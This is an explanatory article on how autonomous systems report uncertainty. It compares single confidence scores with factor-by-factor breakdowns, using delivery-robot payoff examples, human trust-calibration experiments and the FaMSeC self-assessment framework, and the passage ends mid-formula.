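# Factor breakdowns and single scores for communicating the uncertainty of autonomous systems

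## What does an autonomous system tell its operator when it reports uncertainty?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks for long stretches with little human supervision. A person usually still decides which tasks to hand over and when to step in, and those decisions depend on how likely the system is to fail. Engineers have therefore built robots, automated vehicles, advice-giving models and software agents that report their own uncertainty. Some reports give a single number, while others list the sources of uncertainty and grade each one.

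A small wheeled robot that delivers parcels in a hilly town might display "70% likely to succeed" before a trip. The operator can send the robot, steer it by remote control or take the parcel herself. For the same trip, the display could give a dirty camera lens and a steep slope as the causes of trouble, with a grade for each factor it lists: image quality poor, slope near the limit, battery good.

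The "70%" is a *single score*, meaning one number, label or signal (such as an amber light) that sums up how confident a system is or how likely it is to fail. The list is a *factor breakdown*, which names several contributors to the system's uncertainty and gives each its own value. These values need not add up to a total, and "poor", "near the limit" and "good" don't. The list is attractive because it can point to a problem the operator can fix, such as a dirty lens.

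A *calibrated score* matches observed frequencies, so about 70 of every 100 deliveries scored at 70% arrive. Calibration is a property of many trips together, so one lost parcel does not refute a score of 70%. It is also a fairly weak property, because a robot that completes 70% of its deliveries could show "70%" before every one and be perfectly calibrated without helping its operator decide which parcels to carry herself.

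### What counts as a factor

Researchers use the word "factor" for at least five different things, and results about one kind do not automatically carry over to another.

| What the factor is | Example on the delivery robot | Do the values add up to a total? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A part of the decision process | Quality of the route planner | No |
| A kind of uncertainty | Random traffic, or too little experience of snow | Yes, on the right scale |
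| An input feature | Slope angle, blur in the camera image | Yes, if the method is additive |
| A vehicle function | Braking, obstacle detection | No |
| A passage of an output | One doubtful sentence in a written trip report | Not to a probability of being right |

A *competence factor* is a graded property of one part of the decision process. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses five, ranging from how well the system interpreted its user's intention to its record on similar tasks. These grades can't simply be added together, partly because the parts depend on one another. For example, a more detailed model of the road network is better, but the planner then needs more computing time to find an equally good route. Without that time, the planner's grade falls, and the worse route also lowers the grade for the expected outcome.

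*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from variability in the outcome that more examples of the same kind would not remove. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in what the system has learned, which more data or a better model could reduce. In the usual mathematics, the two add up as variances but not as standard deviations. Suppose a predicted delivery time has a variance of 25 square minutes, with 16 from traffic and 9 from gaps in what the model has learned. An operator would rather read minutes than square minutes, so a designer takes square roots to get standard deviations. The parts are then 4 and 3 minutes, but the total is 5 minutes rather than 7.

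Some methods break down the reported quantity by input feature with an *additive attribution*, whose parts sum exactly to the difference between that quantity and a baseline. If the robot's score is 90% on an average trip and 70% today, an additive attribution might assign 12 of the missing 20 points to the slope and 8 to the blurred image. The best-known rule for dividing the points is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory and gives each contributor its average marginal effect over all orders in which contributors can be added. The rule guarantees that the parts sum to the difference, so the exact sum is not evidence that the slope and the blurred image account for the risk in those proportions.

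Grades for vehicle functions cannot be added in this way, because failing brakes can end a trip no matter how well the steering works.

Breaking uncertainty down by passage is useful for systems that write text or code, because a designer can highlight the doubtful parts. The logarithms of the probabilities that a language model assigns to successive words do sum to the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. But that is the probability that the model produces this wording, not that the text is true.

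### One display with two layers

Several groups took up machine self-confidence in 2015. Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues (2015), in *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*, observed that each component of an autonomous system works well only under certain conditions. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you \[...\] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to earn a user's trust, gives the example of satellite positioning, which is reliable in the open and nearly useless in a tunnel. Hutchins and colleagues proposed that human experts rate each component's competence on a Likert scale, the graded scale used in questionnaires, and that the system display the ratings to its user.

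This was a factor breakdown from the start, and people supplied the values. Israelsen objects that expert ratings lack formal foundations and do not extend easily to other domains. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) points out the practical problem that experts would have to assign the values in advance for every situation the system might meet.

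In work by Kaipa and colleagues, a robot that picks objects out of a bin estimates how well its camera data matches the shape of the target object. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it asks a human for help. Israelsen objects that this method does not necessarily indicate why the confidence is too low.

Aitken, Ahmed and colleagues (2016), in *Assurances and machine self-confidence for enhanced trust in autonomous systems*, tried to have both. Their example was an unmanned ground vehicle that must leave a road network without meeting a pursuer, under the eye of an operator who does not know how its planner works. They proposed five "component assurances", an assurance being any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust:

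- whether the vehicle's model of the world is valid in the current situation
- how good or bad the outcome is likely to be
- how well the planning algorithm is likely to perform on this problem
- how well the system has interpreted the user's commands
- how past missions went

The vehicle would combine the five components into a single value from −1 (a complete lack of confidence) to 1, with 0 meaning total uncertainty. Israelsen wrote that each component would be useful alone, and that the composite was meant to let a user, possibly a novice, judge the vehicle quickly. This was still a proposal when he wrote. An algorithm existed for only one of the five components, the expected outcome, and nobody had tested the composite on people.

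Israelsen and Ahmed later described the total as a shorthand signal that users could break down as needed. In this line of work, the single score and the factor breakdown therefore began as layers of one display, with the number on top and the reasons underneath, so the original proposal did not have to settle which was better.

How five values become one is less clear than the picture of layers suggests. Israelsen puts the word "sum" in quotation marks. On the scale in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), −1 means that some aspect of the task lies completely outside the system's competence, and +1 means that all aspects lie well within it. An ordinary average does not fit this description, because four factors at +1 and one at −1 average 0.6 rather than −1. The 2024 paper by Israelsen and colleagues allows the overall assessment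 to be either the list of separate values or the output of some function that combines them.

The composite also differs from the "70%" on the delivery robot's display because a value of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 does not by itself correspond to a success rate. Nobody can judge whether it is calibrated until someone has compared it with outcomes to find the rate it represents.

### Why the amount of reliance is not enough

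Factor breakdowns and single scores are both meant to help people use the system when they should. *Reliance* is the observable act of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. *Trust* is a state of mind, a willingness to depend on the system. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with what the system can do, so that people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

An operator can rely on a system too much, which is called misuse, or leave a capable system idle, which is called disuse. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes how misuse can lead to disuse. A supervisor who misjudges a robot's abilities may push it past its limits, and the unexpected failure may then discourage the supervisor from using it even for tasks it can do.

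How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it, so questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a matching change in their behaviour. They conclude that designers should aim to calibrate behaviour. Behaviour is also an unreliable measure of trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise studies that equate a programmer's trust with the share of generated code she accepts. She may accept code because she is short of time, and many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust.

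Much of this field still builds on Lee and See's 2004 work on trust in automation. They distinguished three properties of trust, which Baltes and colleagues restate. *Calibration*, in their sense, is the match between a person's trust and the system's real capabilities. *Resolution* is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is low, a large drop in the robot's ability produces only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is how finely trust distinguishes between parts of a system or between situations. An operator who trusts the robot on flat streets and doubts it on hills has more specific trust than one who finds it "fairly reliable". A factor breakdown seems suited to making trust more specific, but experiments are needed to show whether people use it that way.

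Counting how often operators rely on a robot does not show whether they rely on it for the right runs. For example, two operators might each face ten delivery runs, five of which the robot would complete. Both send the robot on five runs and do the other five by hand. The first picks exactly the five runs the robot can complete, while the second picks at random.

| | First operator | Second operator (average) |
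| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs left to the robot | 5 | 5 |
| Of these, runs it completes | 5 | 2.5 |
| Of these, runs it fails | 0 | 2.5 |
| Runs done by hand that the robot could have completed | 0 | 2.5 |
| Right decisions out of 10 | 10 | 5 |

Both operators have a reliance rate of 50%, the same as the robot's success rate, so both look ideal when judged by average reliance. Yet the second has only a 1 in 252 chance of matching the first's choices. Her overall level of trust may be correct, but it is unrelated to the run in front of her. Baltes and colleagues discuss a related distinction from philosophy between well-grounded and justified trust. A person who trusts a system to the right degree by chance has well-grounded trust, but it is not justified because no good evidence led her to it.

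By the same arithmetic, more reliance is not necessarily an improvement. If a new display led both operators to send the robot on seven of the ten runs, each operator would have at least two failures, however carefully they chose the runs.

The difficulty also arises with measures more complex than simple counts. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates trust while people use it. The system computes one number between 0 and 1 for the user's trust, mostly from whether the user adopts its answers, and another for the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold, the system classifies the user as over-trusting. The researchers tested it in hiring, financial and legal scenarios, with 144 logged steps in fifteen sessions, and found two problems with this criterion. The trustworthiness estimate started from a global benchmark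 instead of evidence about the task, and thresholds meant to react to risk did not produce risk-sensitive interventions. They traced both problems to the decision to compare two scalars, and concluded that the criterion should use the underlying evidence. Fifteen sessions with one system hardly establish a general finding, but the result agrees with the example of the two operators, which showed that two averages can match while the individual decisions are poor.

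### The comparison that would settle the question

The main question is whether operators make better decisions with a factor breakdown than with a single score. To test this, an experimenter would give separate groups of operators the same robot and the same runs, and compute both displays from the same estimates. One group would see the score, another would see the factors, and a third could see both, as in Aitken's design. For each group, the experimenter would count the runs operators hand over that the robot would complete, and the runs they keep that the robot would fail.

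Comparing operators who see a factor breakdown with operators who see no uncertainty information can't show whether a breakdown works better than a single score. If the operators with the breakdown do better, the gain may come simply from having some signal about which runs are risky, which a single score might have provided just as well.

The score and the breakdown should also be based on the same information, for a similar reason. Suppose the robot computes its 70% from the map alone, while the breakdown also includes a reading of the dirty lens. Operators with the breakdown may well choose better, but a score that took the lens into account, and dropped to 55%, might have helped them as much. The experiment would then have measured the benefit of adding the lens reading, rather than the benefit of showing a breakdown. Even when both are based on the same information, the breakdown shows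 operators more of it, because many combinations of slope and lens condition produce the same 70%. The experiment should test whether that extra detail helps.

If the operators are also allowed to wipe the lens or choose a flatter street, they change which deliveries the robot can complete, so the experimenter has to count the completed deliveries and measure how long they took.

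## What does a single score preserve, and what does it lose?

### When the only choice is to go or cancel

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot can only send it or cancel the trip. A completed delivery is worth 10 to her, a failed one is worth −20, and cancelling is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, sending the robot is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to 30p − 20. This is positive when p is above 2/3 (about 67%), so she should send the robot above that threshold and cancel below it. At 70%, sending it is worth 1 on average.

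In general, going ahead is better than cancelling when the probability of success is above (C − F)/(S − F), where S, F and C are the values of success, failure and cancelling. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives the rule for any choice between two actions with two possible outcomes. If both right decisions are equally good and both mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

With a calibrated score, the operator can apply the threshold to the number on the display. Sending the robot on every trip scored at 70% earns an average of 1 per trip, whatever mix of dirty lenses and steep slopes lies behind the score. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make the same point using the decision to carry an umbrella. If the penalty is 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one, the best rule is to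 carry it when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same rule, even if the forecast is far from the best possible.

A breakdown can improve on this only if the score leaves out information the robot has. Suppose half of all trips have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, but the robot shows "70%" for every trip. The score is calibrated but uninformative, like one of the predictors in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), and the operator sends the robot every time and averages 1. Showing 90% or 50% for each trip instead would let her cancel the worse trips and average 3.5 without a breakdown. Once the score reflects all the information the robot has, the reasons behind a 70% cannot change it, so the operator has no use for them.

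Relying on a single score also assumes that all failures are equally bad. Suppose a robot earns 10 points if it succeeds and 0 if it isn't sent, but loses 5 if a dirty lens makes it stop and 35 if it tips over on a steep slope. A 30% chance of failure is then acceptable with the dirty lens but not on the slope. If the two cases are equally common, an operator who sees only "70%" sends the robot every time and averages 1 point. An operator who knows the cause sends it only when the lens is the problem and averages 2.75 points.

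### When the operator can clean the lens

In the next example, every failure again costs 20, but the operator has a third option, cleaning the lens, which costs 1. The score is 70%, and she knows that the lens causes the risk on half of the trips with this score and the slope causes it on the other half. Cleaning the lens cuts the chance of failure from 30% to 5% if the lens is the cause, but doesn't change it if the slope is.

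| Plan | Value if the lens is the cause | Value if the slope is the cause | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send without cleaning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean, then send | 7.5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Clean only if the lens is the cause, then send | 7.5 | 1 | 4.25 |

The 7.5 is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, minus 1 for the cleaning. An operator who sees only the score can't do better than cleaning the lens every time, which averages 3.75 per trip. If the display also names the cause, she can follow the last plan and average 0.5 more.

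That 0.5 comes entirely from avoiding needless cleaning. The robot completes 82.5% of its deliveries under both cleaning plans, so an experimenter who counted only completed deliveries would find that the breakdown made no difference. Most of the improvement over just sending the robot comes from cleaning the lens, which raises the average from 1 to 3.75 even without a breakdown. If only the operators with a breakdown could clean the lens, an experimenter would therefore attribute 3.25 to the breakdown instead of 0.5.

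The value of knowing the cause depends heavily on the price of cleaning. If cleaning were free, the operator would always clean, so knowing the cause would be worth nothing. That value rises with the price, peaking at 1.875 when cleaning costs 3.75. At that price, an operator with only the score is indifferent between always cleaning and never cleaning. Above it, the value falls, reaching zero at 7.5, where cleaning isn't worthwhile even when the lens is certainly the cause.

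A designer could also reach 4.25 by showing a score for each action, without naming a cause. The display would show 70% for leaving now and either 95% or 70% for leaving after a cleaning. This works if the designer knows in advance what the operator can do. Naming the cause is more flexible, because an operator who reads that the slope is the problem may think of a flatter street the designer never listed.

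### How accurate the named cause has to be

Suppose the display names the right cause with probability a, whichever cause it is. An operator who always follows it cleans when the display names the lens and doesn't when it names the slope. She averages 7.5a + 1(1 − a) when the lens is the cause and 1a + 0(1 − a) when the slope is. The mean of the two is 0.5 + 3.75a, which equals 3.75 when a is 13/15, or about 87%.

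| Accuracy of the named cause | Operator who always follows it | Ideal operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.38 | 3.75 |
| 80% | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| 87% (13/15) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| 100% | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The ideal operator in the last column knows how often the display is wrong. At 80% accuracy, when the display names the slope, she still gives the lens a 20% chance of being the cause. Cleaning and sending is then worth 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 she gets without cleaning. So she cleans whatever the display names, and the breakdown adds nothing for her. An operator who trusts it completely loses 0.25 per trip compared with one who never looks at it. (A display that was wrong more than 13 times in 15 would be useful again, since the ideal operator could do the opposite.)

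A single accuracy figure also hides which mistakes the display makes. Mistaking a lens problem for a slope problem lowers the operator's result by 6.5, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 1. Suppose one display identifies every lens problem but only 60% of slope problems, and another does the reverse. Both are 80% accurate overall. An operator who follows the first averages 4.05, which is better than with the score alone, while one who follows the second averages 2.95, which is much worse. Tests of whether a breakdown is correct therefore need to report errors separately for each cause.

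### Why more information can still do harm

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. An operator who sees both a score and a breakdown can ignore the breakdown and act on the score, so the pair is at least as informative as the score alone, whatever the payoffs and available actions.

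The guarantee does not cover a breakdown shown instead of the score. An operator cannot work out "70%" from "image quality poor, slope near the limit, battery good", so one who sees only these grades may make worse go-or-cancel decisions than one who sees only the number. Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of information sources unranked, and it often cannot rank a score against a set of coarse grades.

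In a closely related theorem about a single decision maker, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024) describes the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Extra grades on a display are not free, because an operator who supervises forty robots needs time to read each grade and could spend that time on another robot.

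Extra information that takes no effort to read cannot make an ideal operator's decisions worse if it is accurate or if she knows its error rate. When a breakdown does make decisions worse, it must contain errors that the operator fails to allow for, or she must misuse what it shows. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the benefit of AI advice in general as the value of its information beyond what the person already knows, minus a penalty for imperfect use. Advice does harm exactly when the penalty exceeds that value.

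The misuse they analyse is correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. In their model, weak AI advice can harm someone who already has much of the same information, because she counts the shared part twice. Showing a breakdown next to a score can lead to the same mistake. The 70% score already reflects the dirty lens. If the operator reads "image quality poor" beside it and lowers her estimate to 60%, she has counted the lens twice, and she cancels a trip that was worth sending.

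### When the operator knows something the robot does not

A breakdown can help even with a go-or-cancel decision if the operator knows something about one factor that the robot doesn't. Suppose she wiped the lens after the robot took its readings, and the display shows a 60% chance of success. The true chance is now 95% if the robot's doubt came from the lens, but still 60% if it came from the slope, in which case she should cancel. If both causes are equally likely and she sees only the score, her best option is to send the robot every time, for an average of 3.25 per trip. If she also sees the cause, she can cancel the slope trips, which lose 2 each on average, and raise her overall average by 1, to 4.25.

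In this situation, a higher score can mean a lower chance of success. A trip scored at 60% because of the lens now has a 95% chance, while a trip scored at 65% because of the slope still has a 65% chance. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. It considers rules under which a person becomes more willing to act as the system's confidence or her own confidence rises, as a sensible person normally would. In infinitely many situations, every such rule leads to worse decisions than the best possible ones, even though the system's score is perfectly calibrated.

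Their remedy keeps the single score but calibrates it separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game with 703 people to test whether the relation between the person's confidence and the AI's matters in practice. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, saw an AI's probability that it was red, and then gave a final guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the experimenters biased which cards some players saw, which changed how well the players' confidence aligned with the AI's.

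Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the groups with the better fit ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. However, the groups had seen differently biased cards, so the AI's score was not the only influence on their guesses. A cleaner comparison, which kept the worst group's bias and adjusted only the AI's score, showed an improvement of about 2 percentage points.

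Designers can estimate how much a system could add to people's private knowledge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares the best payoff achievable with the information already reflected in people's decisions to the best payoff achievable when new information is added. An AI model that scored higher on this measure also produced larger gains over people working alone. Before recruiting participants to test a breakdown, designers could use the same calculation to find an upper limit on what it might add.

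### What people do with a single score

A miscalibrated score does not always lead to a bad decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration by the payoff people lose when they act as if the score were correct. If the robot shows 75% for trips that succeed 60% of the time, the operator sends it and loses 2 per trip. If it shows 85% for trips that succeed 95% of the time, she loses nothing, because she would send it either way. An operator who knows how the score is distorted could also correct it in her head. Several experiments offer evidence on whether people can do this.

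In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which showed less confidence than its accuracy justified. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from about 0.063 to 0.041 on a scale where 0 is perfect. The novices had started out overconfident, and seeing the cautious probabilities made their judgements less extreme. Accuracy in sorting the images improved by 3 to 4 points in all three groups. The experiment measured judgement after the AI was removed, so it is not evidence that operators should see a miscalibrated score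 while making decisions.

People don't necessarily act on a confidence score when they have other cues. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI systems answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. When the score is the only cue and feedback is immediate, people learn to use it quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, from its stated confidence alone. The AI was right half the time, and an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly.

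| Confidence shown by the AI | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, people had fully compensated for a score that ran too high or too low. A reversed score was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw one failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Conditions were favourable because everyone learned the right answer after every trial, whereas an operator who cancels a trip never finds out whether the robot would have made it.

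Calibrating a score that is only mildly wrong may have little effect on how people respond to it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed rain forecasts to 150 people and predictions of loan repayment to 175 others. Calibration cut the average error from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for the rain forecasts, and from about 6 to under 1 for the loan predictions. It did not change people's reported trust or how closely their actions followed the predictions. With 30 to 35 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

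A correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, did strengthen the link between prediction and action. People tend to treat a stated 90% as if it were about 80%, so the corrected display shows 90% when the calibrated chance is 80%. Reported trust again stayed the same. The researchers measured whether actions followed the predictions, not whether the decisions were good. The displayed number is also no longer calibrated, so it would mislead an operator who took it literally.

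Larger distortions do harm when people get no feedback. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 126 people guessed which of three American cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

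| Average confidence shown | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help | People who judged its calibration correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (matched) | 11.9 points | not compared here |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 26% |

The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice. Reported trust did not differ between the groups. "Matched" means only that average confidence equalled average accuracy, a weaker condition than calibration at every level of the score.

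In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters now recognised the distortion, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than without the warning. The warning and ten practice trials evidently helped less than the 50 trials of feedback in the experiment by Li and Steyvers, though the tasks also differed.

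*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a good uncertainty score adds to a bare prediction. In the study, 445 people predicted facts such as whether a student would pass a course, with either no AI help, an AI's prediction, or the prediction and its uncertainty. The prediction alone raised accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty raised it slightly more, by a barely significant amount (p = 0.049). The researchers used the true answers to make sure the uncertainty information was good, which no deployed system can do, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

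A follow-up study with 600 people compared a single probability with a display of its whole range or distribution, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a set of dots. Accuracy was about the same with all four displays, so the extra detail did not improve it. However, the displays showed only how uncertain the AI was, not the reasons for its uncertainty.

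## How can a robot grade its competence factor by factor?

A robot has to grade each of the reasons behind a score such as 70% before a display can show them. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework for computing these grades in robots that plan ahead. It grew out of the five "component assurances" of Aitken and colleagues, and Israelsen and colleagues describe it most fully in the 2025 journal version of their paper. So far, they have detailed formulas for two of its five factors.

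### The planning problem underneath

FaMSeC starts from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a task in which an agent makes a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, a number that rates how good or bad each step is. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a *solver* is an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest average total reward.

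The paper's example resembles Aitken's pursuit problem, but the vehicle is a truck delivering doughnuts and the pursuer is a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. The state is the positions of the truck and the gang. At each step the truck can go straight, turn, go back or wait. It loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 for getting caught, and gains 1,000 for reaching the destination. A dispatcher decides before each run whether to send the truck.

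A solver can find the best policy exactly on a small map, but this takes too long on a large one, so many robots use Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates many possible futures from the current state and favours the actions that turn out well. Its policy usually improves with computing time, but it examines only a small part of all possible states.

Each of the five factors belongs to a different stage of this process.

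| Factor | Question | What the robot would compute it from | Method so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with user intent | Does the planning problem describe what the user wants? | The user's commands and the rewards derived from them | Ideas for part of it |
| Model quality | Does the world behave as the model predicts? | Logs of actual runs, compared with predictions | Statistical tests for some models |
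| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough for this task? | Simulated rewards, compared with those of a trusted solver | Formula |
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results acceptable? | Simulated results of the policy | Formula |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go? | Records of this robot and others | None yet |

The two factors with formulas come late in the process, when the robot already has rewards and probabilities. The other three concern choices people made when they set up the problem. Alignment with user intent, for example, depends partly on whether the rewards rank the truck's possible behaviours as the user would, and existing techniques for inferring people's preferences could help to measure that. It also depends on whether the problem includes everything the user cares about. If the states leave out the condition of the doughnuts, no choice of rewards can discourage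 the truck from crushing them. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures whether the problem leaves out something the user cares about.

Model quality is easier to grade in principle, because a statistical test can estimate how well the model explains the logs of actual runs. But a truck about to make its first delivery in a new town has no logs from there. Past experience could cover things that the model leaves out. For example, if fuel becomes expensive, the gang may stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush, and this change might show up in another truck's records.

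### Grading the likely outcome

The robot computes the outcome assessment by simulating its policy many times and recording the outcome z of each run, such as the total reward. A person chooses the minimum acceptable outcome, z\*. With the truck's rewards, z\* = 0 means the truck has to arrive within about ten steps, because after that the points lost on the road exceed the 1,000 points for arriving.

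The robot then computes two averages over all simulated runs. The *upper partial moment* (UPM) is the average amount by which outcomes exceed z\*, counting runs below z\* as zero. The *lower partial moment* (LPM) is the average amount by which they fall short of z\*, counting runs above z\* as zero. For example, if z\* = 0 and the outcomes are 25 and −5 with equal probability, the UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and their ratio is 5.

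A ratio between zero and infinity is awkward to read, so the robot converts it to a scale from −1 to 1:

score = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

The number k sets how steeply the score changes when gains and shortfalls are nearly balanced. For k = 1, the score in the example is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5) = 2/3.

With k = 1, the numerator, UPM − LPM, is the average outcome minus z\*, and the denominator is the average distance from z\* in either direction. The score is therefore positive exactly when the average outcome is better than the standard, and close to 1 only when the shortfalls are small compared with the gains.

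The score depends on the standard as well as on the robot. Raising z\* from 0 to 10 in the example lowers the score from 2/3 to 0, and raising it to 20 lowers the score to −2/3, even though the robot would behave the same way. A designer can plot the score for many values of z\* to show which standards the robot is likely to meet.

The operator gains 10 from a successful delivery and loses 20 from a failed one. With cancelling as the standard, a trip with a 70% chance of success has a UPM of 7 and an LPM of 6, so its score is 1/13, or about 0.08. A trip at her threshold of 2/3 scores 0. She can therefore decide whether to send the robot or cancel from the sign of the score alone, as long as the simulation measures outcomes by her own values.

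Israelsen and colleagues object to reporting the policy's average reward, although this would be simpler because the solver already computes it. They argue that an average hides the spread of outcomes and that the size of a reward means little by itself. A designer could double every reward without changing what the truck does.

### One grade can hide very different risks

The outcome score also leaves out a lot of information. These three sets of outcomes all score 2/3 because each has a UPM five times as large as its LPM.

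| Outcomes, with z\* = 0 | Chance of meeting the standard | Average outcome | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +25 or −5, equally likely | 50% | 10 | 2/3 |
| +450 (10% of runs) or −10 (90%) | 10% | 36 | 2/3 |
| +10 (99% of runs) or −198 (1%) | 99% | 7.92 | 2/3 |

An operator who needs a parcel to arrive today would want the third robot, but one who must avoid a large loss might prefer either of the others. Outcome assessment is one factor in a breakdown, but it loses information in the same way as a single score for the whole system. It loses the most information at the ends of the scale. If every simulated run exceeds z\*, the score is 1 whether the runs exceed it by one point or a thousand.

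A variant counts the runs above and below z\* instead of averaging the margins. With k = 1, its score is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of meeting the standard, so a score of 0.4 corresponds to 70%. The three cases in the table score 0, −0.8 and 0.98. This variant suits tasks that either succeed or fail, but it counts a loss of 198 the same as a loss of 5.

Another difficulty is that z has to combine everything that matters into one number. The truck's total reward mixes speed with safety, and an optimal policy may accept a higher risk of capture to save time on the road. *Generalized outcome assessment*, an extension that Israelsen and colleagues describe, replaces the total reward with a ranking of possible results. For a delivery robot, the ranks might be:

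1. parcel lost
2. parcel brought back
3. parcel delivered late
4. parcel delivered on time

Suppose the operator accepts rank 3 or better, and the simulation gives ranks 1 to 4 probabilities of 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%. Rank 3 counts once in the robot's favour and rank 4 twice, so the upper value is 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3. Rank 2 counts once against it and rank 1 twice, so the lower value is 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. The score is (1.3 − 0.3)/(1.3 + 0.3), or about 0.63.

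The designer only has to rank the outcomes, not give a lost parcel a numerical value, but the formula implicitly assigns one by treating each step between ranks as equally large. If the designer splits "on time" into "on time" and "early", with 25% each, the score rises to 0.68 although the robot's performance is the same. The alternative is to score each kind of outcome separately, such as speed and safety, which turns one factor into a breakdown.

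### Grading the planner

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the robot planned badly. Israelsen and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference with an athlete who may be very able but have no chance of winning because the team is too far behind. Solver quality is meant to grade how well the robot plans, separately from how hard the task is.

FaMSeC compares the robot's everyday solver with a *trusted solver*, typically a slower and more thorough one, because the robot can't compute the best possible policy, which would be the ideal standard. Different solvers store their policies in different forms, so the method compares the total rewards that each policy earns in simulation.

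It first measures how much the two sets of rewards overlap, using the *Hellinger distance* H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the rewards roughly follow bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The distance has two defects as a grade. It is the same whether the everyday solver is better or worse than the trusted one, so the formula adds a plus or minus sign. It can also be large when the difference is trivial. Two solvers that earn almost exactly 1 and 2 points have a distance of 1, even if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000. The formula therefore also takes into account the difference between the means, Δμ, as a share of the range R of rewards that the trusted solver earns over many tasks:

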